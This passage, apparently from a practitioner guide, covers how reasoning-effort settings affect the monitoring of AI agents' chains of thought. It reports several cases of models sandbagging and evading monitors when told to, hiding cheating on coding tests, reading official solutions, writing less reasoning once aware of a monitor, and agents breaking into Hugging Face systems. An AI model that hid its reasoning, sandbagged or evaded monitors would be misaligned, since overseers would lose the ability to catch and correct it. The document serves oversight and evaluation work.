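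*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, ran six of the suite's evaluations on 12 models. In each test, a separate monitor read the task's context and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and predicted a property of the model's behaviour. The tests included science questions with answer hints, instructions that gave the model a reason to answer wrongly, and stored information about a user that could sway a recommendation. An operator could run the same kind of test on one model at several effort levels.

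The released tests won't all be relevant to a given agent. The impossible coding tasks suit a coding agent, and the operator can add cases from the agent's own work, such as a version of the `auth.ts` job in which no legitimate edit can make the tests pass. A program can label each run by comparing the test files before and after it to see whether the agent changed them. The operator also needs ordinary jobs on which the agent behaves well, because the score depends as much on clearing good runs as on catching bad ones.

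Evaluators should keep the monitor, its prompt and its own effort level fixed while they vary the agent's effort. Otherwise, a better score could come from a change in the monitor. Running the monitor once with the evidence it will have in real use and once with only the actions shows how much the reasoning adds at each effort level. Evaluators should also record the length of the reasoning and the share of runs with almost none, since empty reasoning explained much of Astra's low score at medium effort.

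Customers of closed models should score the summaries they receive. According to Ansari, as of May 2026 OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens, while Anthropic's Fable models returned no reasoning text by default. An operator who forgets to request the summaries could conclude that effort makes no difference only because the monitor had no reasoning text to read. If the summaries stay short at every effort level, higher effort may help the vendor's monitor but not the customer's.

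Small samples make these scores imprecise too. With 50 bad and 50 good runs at each effort level, a score of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.12. With 200 of each, the margin falls to about 0.06. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result if there are at least three positive cases, but with three cases the true positive rate can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, which is too coarse for choosing an effort level.

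A low score can also come from a faulty test, so someone should read the cases where the monitor's verdict differs from the label. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored much worse than GPT-5 Thinking on a test of whether stored information about a user influenced the answer. When OpenAI checked the false alarms, it found that the reasoning often did use the stored information, as the monitor had reported. The grader had assessed only the final answer, which showed no clear effect, so it marked the monitor wrong. OpenAI decided to drop this test and a second one with a similar problem until it could fix them.

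If the agent does well enough at low effort but is hard to monitor at that level, the operator can ask it follow-up questions after a suspicious run instead of raising the effort level for every run. The operator then pays for extra reasoning only when a run looks suspicious. OpenAI suggests that asking the questions at a higher effort level might help further, though it hadn't tested this. The agent's earlier reasoning has to remain in the conversation, so the operator should ask before switching models or letting the software remove that reasoning.

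The sweep should also record how often the agent misbehaves at each level, because the monitoring score doesn't measure this. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. If a monitor caught 60% of these cases at low effort and 85% at xhigh, the agent would be easier to monitor at xhigh, but undetected cases would rise from 6.4% of all runs to 11.3%. Blocking access to the solutions, as Sun and colleagues later did, would help more than choosing either effort level.

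## Checking that the written reasoning still shows the work

More effort helps a monitor only if the model writes down the work the monitor needs to see. Recent models can do more of that work without writing it down, and can better control what their reasoning shows. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models before release. Some of the properties that make a model monitorable are weakening faster than the institute expected.

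Longer reasoning still made GPT-6 Astra easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests, as it had for the models OpenAI tested in 2025. But a user who switches to a newer model may find it harder to monitor at the same effort level.

### What a model can solve without writing

No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. AISI measured it with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got past problems of about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and the model answers much faster.

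*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a similar method in more detail. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop each model from reasoning before answering. One of their two measures of a question's difficulty was the average time a person needs to solve it.

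The format restrictions matter because a model can also reason inside its answer. If it writes three lines of algebra before giving the requested number, the test is still measuring written reasoning.

Redwood treats the result as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could hide. A better prompt might reveal more ability. In ordinary use, a model could also write harmless text while working on something else, which would give it more passes through its layers than the test allows. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in this way.

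The AISI figure of 40 minutes is better evidence about single decisions than about long agent tasks. It doesn't mean that Astra could silently plan 40 minutes of an agent's work, because a competition problem states everything the solver needs, whereas an agent spends much of its time opening files, running commands and reacting to results, all of which leave a record. Suppose an agent moving customer records has to decide which are duplicates it can delete, and a skilled person would need 20 minutes to work this out. An earlier model probably had to write out its working to decide correctly, but Astra might not.

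### Why newer models need to write less

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what drives no-CoT capability in November 2026. They found that it improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. A base model is a language model that has finished its pretraining on large amounts of text but hasn't yet been through reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

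$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in six, the perplexity falls to 6.

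One plausible reason for the link is that people often leave out their working. A textbook may print a question and only its answer, so a model that predicts the answer well has to do some of the calculation within a single pass. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence for the same link and asks every leading lab to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

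Developers lower perplexity because it makes their models more capable, so progress in pretraining also lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. The user can't undo this with the effort setting.

Some changes in architecture have the same effect. In the earlier example, a model with 100 layers needed at least ten passes to solve a problem with 1,000 dependent steps. If the model sends information through its layers four times before writing each token, it can do 400 steps per pass and needs only three passes. draganover cites a press report that Astra has this kind of looped design. OpenAI maintains that the design explains little or none of Astra's lower monitorability.

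Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that such designs, or agents that exchange internal numbers instead of text, could quickly make reasoning much harder to monitor. Redwood wants companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Customers usually can't see either, so without such disclosures their only warning may be a drop in test results.

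OpenAI calls no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model may write out every step even when it could solve the problem silently, or omit important information even when it needs to write to solve it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* divides necessity into four levels instead of treating it as yes or no. In its experiments, monitoring failures occurred at all three lower levels, on realistic and hard prediction tasks. A low no-CoT score is therefore reassuring, but it can't replace a test of the monitor.

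### Whether a model can control what it writes

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how well a model can change what its written reasoning shows when told to. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request would probably also struggle to keep a plan out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding given keywords or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

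OpenAI tested 13 models, whose scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but every model OpenAI compared at different reasoning lengths was less able to follow the instruction when it reasoned for longer.

This is encouraging for high effort, and simple arithmetic partly explains it. If a model avoids a forbidden word in 99.9% of its sentences, independently each time, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 sentences without a slip, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A monitor may need only one slip. Longer reasoning doesn't help in the same way with an omission that the model has to make just once, such as not mentioning that it skipped a backup.

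AISI later found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only when they were explicitly told to omit something, and gave no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects controllability is mixed. In the March work, a small open model trained on mathematics lost more than nine-tenths of its controllability during reinforcement learning. But Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. The effect seems to depend on the training, so a low score for one model is weak evidence about how its successor will score.

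In March, OpenAI considered models' control over their own reasoning unlikely to be a major risk for monitoring. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it deliberately did badly on evaluations without being detected, and it also evaded the monitors in some sabotage tasks.

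Models may also write differently when they know about the monitor. In the March tests, telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability slightly. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has found that agents write much less reasoning once they learn about a monitor. Operators should therefore be careful about describing the monitor in an agent's system prompt, because this could leave the monitor with less evidence.

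### What this changes about the effort setting

On a stronger model, low effort may leave more of the important work unwritten, because low effort removes text the model doesn't need, and a model that can do more without CoT needs less text. This is an inference, since the no-CoT tests block written reasoning completely and don't compare effort levels. Astra's short reasoning at medium effort is consistent with this.

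High effort doesn't guarantee that the decisive step will be in the text either. If a model can decide within a few passes, it may spend thousands of extra tokens checking the format of its output and never mention why it decided as it did. No published study has measured how often this happens at each effort level. The closest evidence is in Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card reports that Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than Sol. Raising Astra's effort is therefore unlikely to recover all of the lost monitorability.

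There is still a good argument for high effort on difficult work. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because it found no hidden messages in Astra's ordinary-looking text. AISI also considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. But both claims are about what the misbehaviour requires, not the effort level, and an agent at max effort can delete a backup with as little thought as one at low effort.

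| What the agent does | Does it have to write reasoning? | What higher effort probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a failing test | Hardly any, on old or new models | Perhaps a mention of the deletion, but no guarantee |
| Makes a decision that would take a skilled person 20 minutes | Probably on earlier models; perhaps not on Astra | More chances that the reason appears in the text |
| Plans a theft of data over several hours, adapting to each result | Probably on all current models | A longer record, in which it is harder to hide every trace |

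The middle row has changed the most. Anyone who accepted medium effort on an older model because its reasoning always explained such decisions should check whether the new model's reasoning still does.

### Poor work that looks like low effort

A model can misbehave by simply doing less, which needs no plan. Astra underperformed on evaluations without being detected, but OpenAI had instructed it to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that the model underperforms on its own.

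If an agent held back on one kind of job, it might write clumsy code and blame the task's difficulty in its report. Unless the agent mentioned in its reasoning that it was holding back, a monitor would have little evidence to distinguish this from an honest failure.

Such a case could also mislead anyone who chooses effort levels from the record of a run. An agent that stops early or gives up on a good approach looks like one whose effort level is set too low. Raising the level makes sense if that is the cause, but if the agent is holding back for another reason, the user may pay more for the same poor work.

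Comparing results under two descriptions of the same task is a better test, although it takes many runs. Suppose the success rate is 60% under one description and 50% under the other. An evaluator needs nearly 400 independent runs under each description, as in an effort sweep, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A customer with a few dozen runs would probably not notice it.

### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

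Developers can do something about reasoning that leaves too much out. Bakker and Anwar, whose training method improved monitorability in all three of their tests, reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's own answer. For each prompt *x*, the model writes several pairs of a reasoning text *z* and an answer *o*. The training software then calculates how probable each answer is after its own reasoning, compared with its average probability after all *n* reasoning texts for the same prompt:

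$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three texts. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If all four texts are so vague that the answer has a probability of 0.25 after each, the reward is 0.

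The model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. Bakker and Anwar discourage this by penalizing the model for changing which answers follow from a given text. They also concentrate the training on the least informative texts, because the average could be high even if a few runs had useless reasoning.

Their compression experiment is the most relevant to effort settings because it used a length penalty like those used to train models to work at low effort. They trained gpt-oss-120b for 200 steps to shorten its reasoning, then applied their method. A judge model rated each reasoning text from 0 to 4 for how completely and how clearly it explained the answer, and they combined the two ratings into a score.

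| Test questions | Score before compression | Score after compression | Share of the loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

On the science questions, the model recovered more than half of the lost monitorability while keeping four-fifths of the token savings, so short reasoning can still be informative. It recovered less on the mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training. The losses were also small to begin with, at most 0.31 points out of 4, and the judge assessed explanations of ordinary answers, not whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

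In another experiment that tested this directly, Bakker and Anwar trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to cheat on coding tests and hide it from a monitor that read only its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Training with the new method raised this to 37.4%, which still left most of the cheating undetected, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

They also trained a version of the model with a reward for every token of reasoning. Its reasoning averaged about 235 tokens, almost exactly the same as the version trained with their method, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. For this model, the content of the reasoning mattered far more for catching cheating than its length. Raising the effort setting isn't the same as rewarding each token, but the result is a good reason not to treat longer reasoning as proof of better oversight.

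If a model cheats in the same way on every attempt at a task, the formula gives a reward of about 0 whether or not the reasoning text mentions the cheating, because the answer is equally predictable after any text. The method therefore works best when the model's behaviour varies between attempts. Only a developer or someone who trains an open-weight model can use it, so customers of closed models depend on the vendor to apply it.

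Training with length penalties makes reasoning less useful, and so do rewards that don't match what the developer wanted, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which also tests ways to reduce the damage. Developers may therefore need to fix the reward as well as the reasoning.

### Should developers trade monitorability for capability?

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that advances in capability shouldn't come at the expense of the ability to scrutinise AI systems, because unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They point to the incidents of summer 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a related point about Astra. He considered monitorability a core part of the company's safety strategy and saw no good substitute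 for it, according to the AI newsletter Transformer.

A developer could reply that a less monitorable model is acceptable if it misbehaves less. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2% of runs and a monitor catches 80% of those cases, so it misses misbehaviour in 0.4% of all runs. If a new model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the monitor could catch as few as 60% of cases and still miss no more than 0.4% of all runs.

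The weakness in this reply is that the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. If the new model still misbehaved in 2% of runs but the monitor caught only 40% of cases instead of 80%, the number of flags would halve, while undetected misbehaviour would triple to 1.2% of runs. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also suggest. But as monitorability falls, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour, so developers need checks that don't depend on the model's reasoning.

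### Checks to repeat at each model change

Operators can learn much of what they need by running the old and new models side by side. The checks below assume that both models have the same tasks, tools and monitor.

| Check | How to run it | What to do if the new model does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Compare the monitorability and controllability results in the two system cards | Finish the other checks before moving risky jobs |
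| Length of reasoning | Run both models at the same effort level, and record the median number of reasoning tokens and the share of runs with almost none | Try the next level up |
| Unwritten decisions | Take risky decisions from past runs and ask the model for each answer alone, with reasoning off | Require approval for the actions that carry out those decisions |
| Controllability | Tell the agent to keep a harmless fact out of its reasoning, at low and high effort | Treat reasoning that looks innocent as weaker evidence |
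| Detection | Give the monitor known bad runs and ordinary runs, with and without the reasoning | Improve the monitor, or keep the old model for that job |
| Awareness of the monitor | Repeat some runs with a prompt that mentions the monitor | Take such mentions out of the agent's prompt |

System cards don't all cover the same topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on monitorability in ordinary conditions, controllability, evasion of monitors and AISI's external evaluation. If a vendor publishes nothing on these topics, the operator's own tests matter more.

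Users can easily turn reasoning off on many open-weight models. Astra doesn't allow this, so its users would have to run it at low effort and keep only the answers whose usage records show no reasoning tokens. That sample will make the model look better than it is, because the model tends to skip reasoning on problems that are easy for it. Customers who receive only summaries also can't run the controllability check properly, because a forbidden fact could appear in the full text but not in the summary.

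The detection check needs the most data. An operator needs about 80 bad runs from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that a monitor's catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60%. Smaller companies could start by measuring the length of the reasoning, which takes only a few runs. Length was an early sign of Astra's lower monitorability at medium effort.

When several results get worse together, the operator can save a lot of work by investigating them in the right order. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, and looks for the earliest one that fails. An operator can do the same here. If the reasoning is nearly empty, a better monitor won't find much in it, so the operator should first try a higher effort level. If the reasoning is long but leaves out the decisive step, more effort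 is less likely to help, and the operator should put the safeguard on the action itself. If the step is there but the monitor misses it, the operator should change the monitor and can leave the agent's effort level as it is.
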